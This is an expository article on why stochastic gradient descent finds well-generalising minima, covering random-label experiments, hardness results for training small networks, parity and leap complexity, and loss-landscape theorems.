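# Why stochastic gradient descent finds good minima, and whether neural networks can have generalisation guarantees

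## How neural networks are trained, and what remains unexplained

A neural network is a function whose behaviour depends on a large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Image classifiers, speech recognisers and language models such as ChatGPT are all neural networks. To train a network, a computer starts with random weights and changes them a little at a time, so that the network's output on a collection of examples comes closer to the desired output. The standard procedure is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which has many variants. Each step depends only on how small changes to the current weights would affect the network's output on examples in the collection. Yet the resulting networks usually work well on new examples. Why they do, and whether anyone can guarantee it for a particular network, are still open problems.

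### Weights, loss and gradient steps

Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the network's output on an input $x$ when its weights are $\theta$. A small network with one hidden layer has the form

$$f(x;\theta)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j \max(0,\; w_j\cdot x+b_j).$$

Each of the $m$ terms is a hidden unit. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the input, replaces a negative result with zero (called ReLU), and contributes to the output with weight $a_j$. Deep networks stack many layers of these units, each feeding the next. The pattern of layers is called the architecture, and $\theta$ collects all the $a$'s, $w$'s and $b$'s.

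Training needs $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct label $y_i$, and a penalty $\ell$ for wrong outputs. The training loss is the average penalty:

$$L(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),y_i\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased. A small enough step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. The second derivatives form a matrix, the Hessian $H$, which describes curvature. At a minimum $\theta^*$ the gradient is zero, and nearby

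$$L(\theta^*+\delta)\approx L(\theta^*)+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta .$$

Moving a distance $r$ along an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\lambda r^2$. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness, and a minimum with low sharpness is called flat.

SGD saves work by computing the gradient on a small random batch $B$ of the examples:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\nabla\ell\big(f(x_i;\theta_t),y_i\big).$$

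Here $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate, and one pass through all the examples is an epoch.

A network with a single weight, $f(x;w)=wx$, can illustrate one training step. Suppose the penalty is $\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$ and the two training examples are $(x,y)=(2,3)$ and $(1,\,0.5)$. At $w=0.5$ the outputs are 1 and 0.5, so the penalties are 2 and 0 and the training loss is their average, 1. If the random batch contains only $(2,3)$, the derivative of its penalty is $(wx-y)x=-4$, and with $\eta=0.1$ the weight moves to $0.5+0.4=0.9$. The penalties are now 0.72 and 0.08, so the training loss has fallen to 0.40 even though the penalty on the omitted example has risen. With both examples in the batch, the average derivative would have been $-2$ and the weight would have moved to 0.7. The difference between the batch derivative and the full training set's derivative is gradient noise. The curvature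 of the training loss here is the average of $x^2$, which is 2.5 at every value of $w$, but in a real network the curvature varies with the weights.

### Error on new examples

To define success on new examples, learning theory assumes that the training examples and the new ones are independent draws from the same unknown probability distribution $\mathcal D$. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026), a philosophical study of the subject, sets out the standard quantities. The population error of a classifier $h$ is the probability that it mislabels a new example, $\mathbb P_{(X,Y)\sim\mathcal D}[h(X)\neq Y]$. The training error is the fraction of training examples it mislabels. The generalisation gap is the population error minus the training error. Since $\mathcal D$ is unknown, researchers estimate the population error on a test set held back from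 training. A good minimum is a setting of the weights with low training loss and low population error.

Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships, frogs and lorries, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Random guessing gives an error of 90%. One of the networks in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) had 1,649,402 weights, about 33 for each training image. Such a network is overparameterised, meaning it has enough weights to fit the training data in many different ways. Fitting every training example, including any mislabelled ones, is called interpolation.

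Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights can give any desired outputs on any $n$ distinct inputs of $d$ numbers each. The construction projects the inputs onto distinct points on a line, then places the threshold of one hidden unit just below each point. The lowest point activates one unit, the next activates two, and so on. The output weights can then be chosen in order, so that each sets the output on its own point without changing the outputs on earlier points. For the CIFAR-10 training images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, about 102,000 weights would be enough.

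### Networks that fit random labels

The construction proves that such weights exist, but that isn't evidence that SGD finds them. To test whether it does, Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one, so the labels had no relation to the images. They then trained standard architectures on this data without changing the step sizes or any other setting.

With the true labels and no extra techniques, a small version of the Inception image network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. With random labels, it still reached 100% on the training images but only 9.78% on the test images, which is chance. The generalisation gap grew from about 14 percentage points to 90, although the network and the algorithm were the same. A plain network with one hidden layer of 512 units fitted 99.34% of the random labels. On ImageNet, with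 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a full-sized Inception fitted 95.20% of the random labels without retuning. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. When only some labels were corrupted, the networks still fitted everything, and test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels.

The random-label experiment rules out one natural explanation of good generalisation, which is that the architecture can express almost any function but SGD only ever reaches a small family of simple ones. Classical theory would then predict a small generalisation gap. But as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a small family could not have fitted the random labels, so training error would have been high, and it was not. For the same reason, bounds that depend only on the capacity of the set of reachable functions are useless for these networks. The experiment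 does not rule out that the kind of function SGD finds depends on the data. SGD might find a simple function when one fits, and a complicated one when no simple one does.

Zhang and colleagues also switched off the usual regularisers, which are techniques that discourage overfitting. Data augmentation trains on randomly cropped or altered copies of the images, and weight decay ($\ell_2$ regularisation) penalises large weights. With both removed, the small Inception's test accuracy fell about three points, from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet the drop was much larger, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but random guessing would score only 0.1%. Regularisers therefore help, sometimes a lot, but the networks keep most of their test accuracy without them.

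### A bad minimum that SGD can reach

*Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, 2019) showed that some minima SGD could plausibly reach are bad even when the labels are true. The random-label runs had left this question open because they changed the data.

They first made several copies of each training image, blanked out a random subset of pixels in each copy, and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network on this set with plain SGD until it fitted the labels or, where an architecture could not reach 100%, until it stopped improving. Then, starting from those weights, they trained the network on the original images with the true labels. Building the bad starting point uses the images but not their true labels. For ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case. The test accuracies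 were as follows.

| Training method with true labels | From random weights | After fitting random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

The most important result is in the top row, where the same architecture, data and algorithm gave two networks that both fit every true label, but one makes almost three times as many mistakes on new images. Across the other architectures and datasets, accuracy on new images dropped by as much as 40 points. Plain SGD also moved the weights much less from the bad start, by about 0.2 times the size of the final weights, compared with 0.95 from a random start. It seems to have changed the memorising network just enough to correct its labels.

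The reason training improves in the lower rows is less certain. Liu and colleagues credit explicit regularisation, and argue that it steers the search even far from any minimum. But momentum alone closes nearly the whole gap, and it is not a penalty. It adds a running average of past gradients to each step, and at the setting used here, 0.9, it makes steady movement about ten times as fast. A larger effective step may therefore explain part of the improvement. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that unusually large steps could free plain SGD from a bad start, so they kept to standard step sizes. NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020), written when the conference accepted the work, asked them to weaken their claim to say that explicit regularisation "can be" stronger than implicit bias. It also raised the possible trade-off with step size.

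*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that fitting random labels first can help later training as well as hurt it. In those experiments the later training used new images, whereas Liu and colleagues reused the images whose wrong labels the network had already memorised. The existence result still holds. Low training loss on true labels does not imply low population error, and SGD's starting point can decide which of the two kinds of minimum it reaches.

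### Three questions

*Why does training reach low loss?* Minimising the training loss of a network is intractable in the worst case, and a method that only steps downhill could in principle get stuck almost anywhere. In the experiments above it rarely did, even when the labels were random. Zhang and colleagues concluded that whatever makes optimisation easy must be different from whatever makes the trained network generalise, because with random labels optimisation is still easy but the network doesn't generalise.

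*Why does SGD reach a good minimum and not a bad one?* SGD will reach a bad minimum if it starts in the wrong place, but from ordinary random weights it usually does not. The explanation must lie in the combination of data, architecture, starting point and algorithm, and the candidates include gradient noise, step size and the large number of good solutions. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) treat this question and the previous one as unresolved in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, an optimistic survey of the field. They think the broad answers are probably right (an implicit bias towards simple functions, and a very high number of dimensions that makes descent easy), but that nobody has yet specified how these effects arise in real networks.

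A proof in advance that a network will perform well usually takes the form of a generalisation bound: with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training data, the population error is at most some number. On CIFAR-10, a bound of 90% or more would be vacuous, because guessing at random among the ten classes gives 90% error. Proving a bound is a separate matter from explaining why networks succeed, since a network can generalise without any guarantee. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the classical guarantees are demanding because they must hold for every possible distribution, including those unlike any real images or text. A bound also covers only new examples from the distribution that produced the training data, so it does not apply under distribution shift, when the network is used on a different kind of input.

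### How language models differ

Researchers developed most of the theory while studying image classifiers like those above. Today's large language models learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, and their training differs in ways that change the questions somewhat.

Language models do not interpolate their training data. A sentence can usually continue in several ways, so even a perfect predictor would have a loss above zero on fresh text, and in practice training stops long before the model has memorised everything. The ratio of weights to data is also reversed, with more training tokens than weights. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that with fresh text, about 25 training tokens per weight made the best use of a given amount of computing power.

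Language models are also trained on most of their text only once or a few times, whereas an image network might make hundreds of passes over its data. If every batch is new, the batch gradient is on average the gradient of the expected loss on fresh text, so there is no fixed training set to overfit and the generalisation gap nearly disappears. Explaining why such a model reaches low loss then comes close to explaining why it generalises. These become separate questions again when text is repeated, which is becoming more common. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a shift to plentiful computing power and scarce text.

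Chai and Xiong measured how much models gain from repeated text, training models of 23 million to 361 million weights for 1 to 16 epochs. A token in its second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. With up to 20 training tokens per weight, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five epochs; with 300 tokens per weight, it took about ten. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher loss on held-out text than the single pass. These models are small by current standards, but classical overfitting clearly still occurs.

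Hardly anyone trains a large language model with plain SGD. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second, which gives every weight its own step size. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix, averages their gradients over recent steps, and adjusts the result so that the update is roughly equally strong in all its principal directions. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek used Muon for most parts of its V4 models, citing faster convergence and better stability, and kept a variant of Adam for the layers that take in tokens and output predictions. A later report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes a refinement of Muon that handles each attention head separately, and names GLM 5 and Kimi-K3 as other models in which the refinement helped. As Simon and colleagues put it, it is fundamentally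 unclear why Adam and Muon consistently beat SGD on language models. A theorem about plain SGD therefore needs a further argument before it applies to Adam or Muon.

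## Which problems gradient training can and cannot solve

SGD's success needs explaining because fitting a network to data is hard in general. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can fit even a very small network to every possible set of examples, and gradient methods also fail on some simple targets that other algorithms learn quickly. SGD's success on photographs and text must therefore depend at least partly on properties of that data.

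### The cost of fitting a small network

A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Many scheduling and routing problems are NP-hard, and few people expect a fast algorithm for any of them, although the conjecture that none exists (P ≠ NP) is unproved. If the solutions of an NP-hard problem are quick to check, the problem is NP-complete.

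*Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, by Blum and Rivest, dates from the late 1980s and concerns a network with two hidden nodes and one output node. Each node outputs one of two values, depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some choice of weights and thresholds classifies a given set of examples correctly.

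Their proof encodes another NP-complete problem, set splitting, as a training set. The task is to divide some elements into two groups so that no subset on a given list falls entirely within one group. With three elements and the subsets {1,2} and {2,3}, the training set has a negative example for each element, (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). It has a positive example for each subset, (1,1,0) and (0,1,1), and one more positive example at (0,0,0). Suppose the output node accepts an input only if both hidden nodes accept it. The groups {1,3} and {2} solve the splitting problem, and each group gives the weights for one hidden node. The first node computes $-x_1+3x_2-x_3$ and accepts anything above $-\tfrac12$, so the only training examples it rejects are (1,0,0) and (0,0,1). The second computes $3x_1-x_2+3x_3$ with the same threshold and rejects only (0,1,0).

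Conversely, weights that fit the data always give a valid split. This is because a node that accepts (0,0,0) but rejects the negative example of every element in some subset must also reject the sum of those examples, which is the subset's positive example. Six more examples in three extra input dimensions force the output node to behave as assumed.

Threshold nodes have no useful gradient, so the result does not directly apply to modern networks. Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*, proved that even for a single ReLU it is NP-hard to find the weights with the lowest squared error. They encoded as a training set the problem of covering a collection of elements with as few of the available sets as possible. Each set has a weight, intended to be $-1$ if the set is chosen and 0 if not. For each element, one training example has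 output $\max(0,\,1+\text{the sum of the weights of the sets containing it})$ and target 0, which match once a chosen set covers the element. For each set, another example has output $\max(0,\,\gamma+\text{its weight})$ and target $\gamma$, a small positive number, so choosing the set adds error. The size of the smallest cover can then be computed from the lowest possible error.

Linear programming can quickly find a single ReLU that fits the data perfectly, if one exists. Goel and colleagues proved that for two or more ReLUs, finding a perfect fit is NP-hard even when one is known to exist.

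These theorems concern contrived data and networks with far fewer units than examples. Fitting can become easy when the network grows, as in Zhang and colleagues' construction, which fits any labels once there are slightly more than two weights per example. Blum and Rivest had already found a case of this. Training a three-node network whose output node accepts when exactly one hidden node does is also NP-complete (in a version where inputs can take three values). A single threshold node can classify the same examples if it also receives the products of all pairs of inputs, and finding its weights takes only polynomial time. But a more flexible network can fit the examples without finding the rule behind them, so for large networks the harder problem is learning that rule.

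A proper learner must output a network of the same form as the target, while an improper learner may output any predictor, including a much larger network. Goel and colleagues explain that proving improper learning hard from P ≠ NP alone would have consequences that complexity theorists consider very unlikely. Hardness proofs for improper learning therefore assume, as cryptography does, that some problem is hard on average over randomly drawn instances.

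### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changed

If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness rules out training in polynomial time, but it doesn't determine how slow training must be. To get more specific lower bounds, researchers assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is about 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether true-or-false values for $n$ variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. ETH states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c>0$. The strong version, SETH, states that as conditions are allowed to involve more variables, the required time gets arbitrarily close to the $2^n$ of trying every assignment.

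Both hypotheses are false. In October 2026 OpenAI published a faster algorithm for 3-SAT. Apart from a factor polynomial in the size of the formula, its running time is $2^{s(n)}$, where $s(n)$ is at most a constant multiple of

$$\frac{n\,\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}.$$

Since $s(n)/n$ tends to zero, for every positive $c$ the running time is below $2^{cn}$ once $n$ is large enough. Anthropic (2026) published its own refutation of ETH in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which a Claude model had found on 16 October with no human input. Both companies supplied versions of the proof that a computer can check. A month later, Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

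Goel and colleagues' running-time bounds depended on assumptions of this kind. For ReLUs with bounded weights, they gave an algorithm that finds weights whose average squared error is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible. For one ReLU, its running time is $2^{O(1/\epsilon^2)}$ times a polynomial. They argued that the exponent $1/\epsilon^2$ was the best possible, and that for two or more ReLUs, when some choice of weights fits the data perfectly, the exponent could not be much below $1/\epsilon$.

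The bound for two or more ReLUs assumed Gap-ETH, the hypothesis that it takes exponential time even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment breaks at least a fixed fraction of the conditions. An algorithm that decides satisfiability in subexponential time would also make this distinction, so it would disprove Gap-ETH as well.

The bound for one ReLU relied on the assumption that it takes exponential time to find, even approximately, the group of $\kappa$ points with the most links among them in a network of $N$ points with few links each. That assumption is also false. A circuit that counts the chosen points and the links among them needs a number of gates proportional to $N$. The question of whether some $\kappa$ points have at least $\ell$ links among them can therefore be written as a 3-SAT formula with a number of variables proportional to $N$, which the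 new algorithm solves in less than exponential time.

| Hardness result | Assumption | Since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting three threshold nodes | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| Best fit with one ReLU; perfect fit with two or more | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| Exponent $1/\epsilon^2$ for one bounded ReLU | Finding dense groups takes exponential time | Unsupported |
| Exponent $1/\epsilon$ for two or more bounded ReLUs | Gap-ETH | Unsupported |
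| Learning one ReLU improperly, when its weighted sums can be large | Noisy sparse parities are hard to learn | Unaffected |

Refuting ETH does not disprove the bounds derived from it, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The refutation does not provide a faster way to train ReLUs. The new running time is only slightly below exponential, so a slightly weaker hypothesis about 3-SAT might still support bounds almost as strong. Nothing changes in practice either, because according to Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, OpenAI's algorithm is plain exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions, which includes every input that could fit in a computer.

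### Parity and the missing signal

The last row of the table refers to parity, the standard example of a simple rule that gradient methods struggle to learn. An input is a string of $d$ bits, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The label is the product of $k$ of them,

$$y=\chi_S(x)=\prod_{i\in S}x_i,$$

and the learner has to discover the set $S$ of relevant bits. With $d=50$ and $k=3$ there are 19,600 possible sets. Very little data is enough to identify the right one: with 20 random examples, the chance that any wrong set matches all the labels is below 2%. Computation isn't a problem either. Each example is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, finds $S$ in polynomial time.

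A gradient method has to find $S$ from averages, which give almost no sign that a guess is partly correct. Suppose the relevant bits are 1, 2 and 3 and the learner guesses 1, 2 and 4. The guess times the label is $x_3x_4$, which is $+1$ half the time, so the guess has zero correlation with the label, just like a guess with no correct bits. Any two different parities are uncorrelated for the same reason.

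The same fact limits the gradient of any network. Let $g_j(x)=\partial f/\partial\theta_j$ be the derivative of the network's output with respect to one weight. If the penalty is $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$, the derivative of the expected loss is

$$\mathbb E[f(x)\,g_j(x)]-\mathbb E[\chi_S(x)\,g_j(x)].$$

Only the second term depends on $S$. Because the parities are mutually uncorrelated, the squares of $g_j$'s correlations with all of them add up to at most its mean square:

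$$\sum_{|S|=k}\big(\mathbb E[\chi_S(x)\,g_j(x)]\big)^2\le\mathbb E[g_j(x)^2].$$

The $\binom dk$ possible sets share this total. The typical signal is therefore at most 1/140 of the size of $g_j$ for $d=50$ and $k=3$, and at most about one four-millionth for $d=100$ and $k=10$. Detecting a correlation of size $c$ above sampling noise takes around $1/c^2$ examples, so the learner needs roughly as many examples as there are possible sets.

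The statistical-query bound extends this argument to every algorithm that learns only from averages. In the statistical-query model, the learner chooses a function $q(x,y)$ with values between $-1$ and $1$ and receives its expected value, with an error of up to $\tau$, instead of seeing individual examples. By the inequality above, the true value differs by more than $\tau$ from a default that does not depend on $S$ for at most $1/\tau^2$ possible sets $S$. If the learner receives the default, it can rule out only those sets. It therefore needs on the order of $\tau^2\binom dk$ queries, which for fixed $\tau$ and $k$ grows as $d^k$. The bound applies to gradient descent with noisy gradients, whatever the architecture.

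The bound does not apply to Gaussian elimination, which uses each example exactly, but Gaussian elimination fails once a small fraction of the labels are wrong. For noisy parities, researchers believe that every algorithm needs about $d^{\Omega(k)}$ steps, and several cryptographic schemes rely on this. The 3-SAT algorithm does not obviously improve on this, because for small $k$ trying all the sets already takes far fewer than $2^d$ steps.

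### How SGD learns small parities

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tested how close SGD comes to this limit. They trained 15 kinds of small network on parities with $d$ = 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which $k$ = 2, 3 or 4 were relevant. Each step used fresh examples, in batches of 1 to 1,024. With the best of four step sizes, every combination reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. The number of steps grew roughly as $d$ raised to a power proportional to $k$, as the lower bound suggests, although the growth became steeper on larger problems.

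The error usually stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell suddenly. The evidence is against explaining this fall as a blind search that eventually got lucky. A blind search would sometimes succeed early, but in a million runs of one setting, none finished much faster than the median. The time to success also depended mainly on the random starting weights, and much less on which examples SGD drew.

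Barak and colleagues traced the progress to a small difference between gradient components. The difference appears in a single ReLU whose weights all start at 1, trained to increase the correlation between its output and the label. The gradient for weight $i$ is, up to sign, the average of $\chi_S(x)\,x_i$ over inputs with a non-negative sum, counting other inputs as zero. If bit $i$ is relevant, $x_i$ cancels one factor of $\chi_S(x)$ and leaves a product of $k-1$ bits. Otherwise the product has $k+1$ bits, and its average is usually closer to zero. With five bits of which two are relevant, the averages are 0.1875 for a relevant bit and $-0.0625$ for an irrelevant one. With 51 bits of which four are relevant, their sizes are about 0.0011 and 0.0001, so seeing the difference clearly takes on the order of a million examples.

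SGD can accumulate this difference over many steps while the error barely moves. Barak and colleagues saw the weights moving steadily during the plateau. They proved that SGD learns parities with a two-layer ReLU network, but the proof requires particular starting weights and batches of around $d^k$ examples. In their experiments, SGD also succeeded with single-example batches, which the theorem does not cover. Many of the networks were too small to succeed without changing their internal features. A method with fixed features, as in the kernel limit of very wide networks, would need around $d^k$ of them.

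Approaching the statistical-query limit is useful only when $k$ is small. With $k=20$ relevant bits out of 1,000, there are about $3\times10^{41}$ possible sets of relevant bits, and tuning would not make SGD practical.

### Staircases and leaps

Most rules are not single parities, but any function of $d$ bits is a weighted sum of them. Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, proposed that the difficulty of a rule depends on how its terms build on one another. Compare

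$$f_1(x)=x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3\qquad\text{and}\qquad f_2(x)=x_1x_2x_3 .$$

$f_1$ and $f_2$ depend on the same three bits. In $f_1$, $x_1$ by itself has a correlation of 1 with the label and every irrelevant bit has zero, so the first gradient steps can easily pick out $x_1$. Once some hidden units respond to $x_1$, the network can detect the term $x_1x_2$, because among products of the form $x_1x_j$ only $j=2$ correlates with the label. It can then find the third bit in the same way. Each stage requires a search over at most $d$ single bits rather than all triples. With $f_2$, every single bit and every pair has zero correlation with the label, so the network has to find all three bits together.

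The leap complexity of a function makes this exact. Let $S_1,\dots,S_r$ be the sets of bits in the terms with non-zero weight. Then

$$\mathrm{Leap}(f)=\min_{\text{orderings}}\;\max_i\;\big|S_i\setminus(S_1\cup\dots\cup S_{i-1})\big| .$$

A function's leap is the largest number of new bits that SGD must find at once, when the terms are taken in the order that makes this number smallest. The staircase $f_1$ has leap 1, $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$ has leap 2, and the isolated term $f_2$ has leap 3. Abbe and colleagues conjectured that SGD needs about $d^{\max(\mathrm{Leap},\,2)}$ steps to learn rules that depend on only a few of the $d$ input bits. With $d = 1{,}000$, $f_1$ would take roughly a million steps and $f_2$ a billion. They proved a version of this for certain functions of normally distributed inputs, using two-layer networks and a modified form of SGD.

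Functions like these belong to a wider family called multi-index models, in which the label depends on the input only through a few weighted sums. Simon and colleagues (2026) list these models among the settings where theorists can solve the learning process mathematically. Leap complexity assumes that SGD uses each example once, so it can overstate the difficulty when examples are reused. Yatin Dandi, Emanuele Troiani and colleagues proved in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) that using the same batch repeatedly can reveal some directions much sooner. On the second use, the network's output already depends on the labels, so the gradient also reflects non-linear functions of them. For a normally distributed $z$, the label $y=z^3-3z$ is uncorrelated with $z$ and $z^2$, but $y^2$ is correlated with $z^2$. This does not help with parity, because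 its labels are always $+1$ or $-1$ and so $y^2$ is always 1.

### Structure in natural data

Whether a rule is easy to learn also depends on the inputs. Suppose that each bit is $+1$ three-quarters of the time, so its average is 0.5, and the label is still $x_1x_2x_3$. The covariance between the label and $x_1$ is now $0.5^2-0.5^4=0.1875$, while for an irrelevant bit it is zero. The relevant bits can therefore be found one at a time, and the isolated term that was hard to learn with balanced bits becomes easy.

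Unlike independent, balanced bits, neighbouring pixels in natural images are strongly correlated, and a patch of fur or a few words of a sentence is usually informative about the label by itself. Staircases have this kind of partial signal, which parity lacks. Since the same networks generalise from true labels and fail on random labels or large parities, the success of SGD must depend on some structure in natural data, but the hardness results don't identify it. Simon and colleagues write that although we can inspect every training example, data distributions "have defied simple characterization". For example, we can't calculate the leap complexity of CIFAR-10, because we have no formula for the rule that connects pixels to labels and no theory that allows for correlated pixels.

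## The shape of the loss surface and the proofs of convergence

The training loss can be pictured as a surface with one horizontal dimension for each weight and the loss as its height, so training amounts to moving downhill. One explanation of why training reaches low loss is that this surface has few poor local minima where training could get stuck, at least in large networks. Proofs show that some networks have none. But their surfaces can still have long flat stretches, so proving that SGD reaches a global minimum requires further assumptions.

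### A surface with two weights

A network with one hidden unit and no ReLU has output $uvx$, where $u$ and $v$ are its two weights. If the only training example is $x=1$ with label 1, the loss is

$$L(u,v)=\tfrac12(uv-1)^2 .$$

The gradient, $(uv-1)(v,u)$, is zero at the origin and wherever $uv=1$. At the origin the loss is 0.5, and the Hessian has eigenvalue $-1$ in the direction $u=v$ and $+1$ in the direction $u=-v$. The loss falls in the first direction and rises in the second, so the origin is a saddle. Every point with $uv=1$ is a global minimum, so this surface has no bad local minima.

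The minima lie on a hyperbola, with one branch where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. They all compute the same function, but their sharpness, $u^2+v^2$, varies, which affects whether training with large steps can settle there. The loss is zero along each branch, but it can rise on a straight line between two minima. For example, it is 0.16 halfway between $(2,\,0.5)$ and $(0.5,\,2)$. Any path from one branch to the other must pass through $uv=0$, where the loss is 0.5.

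A second hidden unit removes this barrier. The output becomes $(u_1v_1+u_2v_2)x$, and we start at $u_1=v_1=1$, $u_2=1$ and $v_2=0$. If we lower $v_1$ to 0 while raising $v_2$ to 1 at the same rate, the output doesn't change. The first unit now contributes nothing, so we can move $u_1$ from 1 to $-1$ without affecting the output. We then lower $v_1$ to $-1$ while returning $v_2$ to 0, again at the same rate. This takes the first unit from the positive branch to the negative one with zero loss throughout.

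Saddles can still delay training. From $u=v=0.001$ with step size 0.1, gradient descent takes about 50 steps to reduce the loss from 0.50 to 0.49, but only about 30 more to get it below 0.01.

### Bad local minima in small and large networks

A deep linear network has no nonlinearities such as ReLUs, so its output is a product of weight matrices applied to the input. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that with squared error these networks have no bad local minima, whatever their depth and layer widths. Every point with zero gradient is either a global minimum or a saddle. The proof makes mild assumptions about the data, namely that the input has at least as many dimensions as the output and that certain matrices built from the data have full rank and distinct eigenvalues. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) proved that there are also no bad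 local minima with any convex differentiable loss, provided the hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input or all at least as wide as the output.

Saddles can be harder to escape in deeper networks. Kawaguchi proved that in linear networks with one hidden layer, every saddle has a direction of negative curvature, but with two or more hidden layers, some saddles have none. For example, the three-weight loss $\tfrac12(uvw-1)^2$ has a saddle at the origin, where its Hessian is zero. Gradient descent with step size 0.1 needs about 9,900 steps to grow all three weights from 0.001 to 0.1, compared with 49 steps for the two-weight loss $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$.

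A deep linear network can only compute linear functions, so the theorem's value depends on whether ReLU networks behave similarly. Kawaguchi extended the theorem to ReLU networks by assuming that the input does not affect which paths through the network are active. But ReLU networks are non-linear because the input does affect which paths are active, so the assumption removes the non-linearity.

Without it, the result fails for small ReLU networks. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) studies about the easiest case possible. The inputs are normally distributed, and a target network of $k$ ReLU units with perpendicular weight vectors produces the labels. The trained network has the same form, so it can fit the labels perfectly, and the loss is the expected squared error, so there is no shortage of data. The paper proves that bad local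 minima exist for every $k$ from 6 to 20.

The proof starts from points where gradient descent, run on a computer, stopped with almost zero gradient and a loss well above zero. It uses exact arithmetic to bound the curvature and the third derivatives around such a point. If the curvature is large enough, the loss is higher everywhere on a small sphere around the point than at the point itself, so a local minimum must lie inside the sphere. In the minimum found for $k=6$, five units nearly match five of the target's units, while the sixth points largely away from the target's remaining unit.

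Safran and Shamir also ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each combination of sizes and counted how often it ended in such a minimum.

| Units in the target | Same number of units | One extra unit | Two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none | none |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | none |
| 18 | 90.0% | 36.9% | none |

Gradient descent therefore gets stuck in bad minima more often with larger targets, but at these sizes a couple of spare units were enough to avoid this. The loss at these minima is also low. For $k=6$ it is about 0.025, compared with 3.9 for a network that always outputs zero. A minimum like this is good enough if training only has to reach a low loss, as is usually the case in practice.

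Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, proved that every sublevel set is connected in some much wider networks. The sublevel set at height $\alpha$ is the set of all weights with $L(\theta)\le\alpha$. Such a network has no bad local valleys, and all its global minima belong to one valley. *On the loss landscape of a class of deep neural networks* (2018) defines a bad local valley as a connected piece of a sublevel set in which the loss cannot get arbitrarily small. The theorem requires the first hidden layer to have at least $2N$ units, where $N$ is the number of training examples, and the later layers must not widen towards the output. The activation must be piecewise linear and always increasing, which allows leaky ReLU (a version with a slight slope for negative inputs) but not ReLU itself. Nguyen (2021), in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*,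 reduced the required width to $N+1$.

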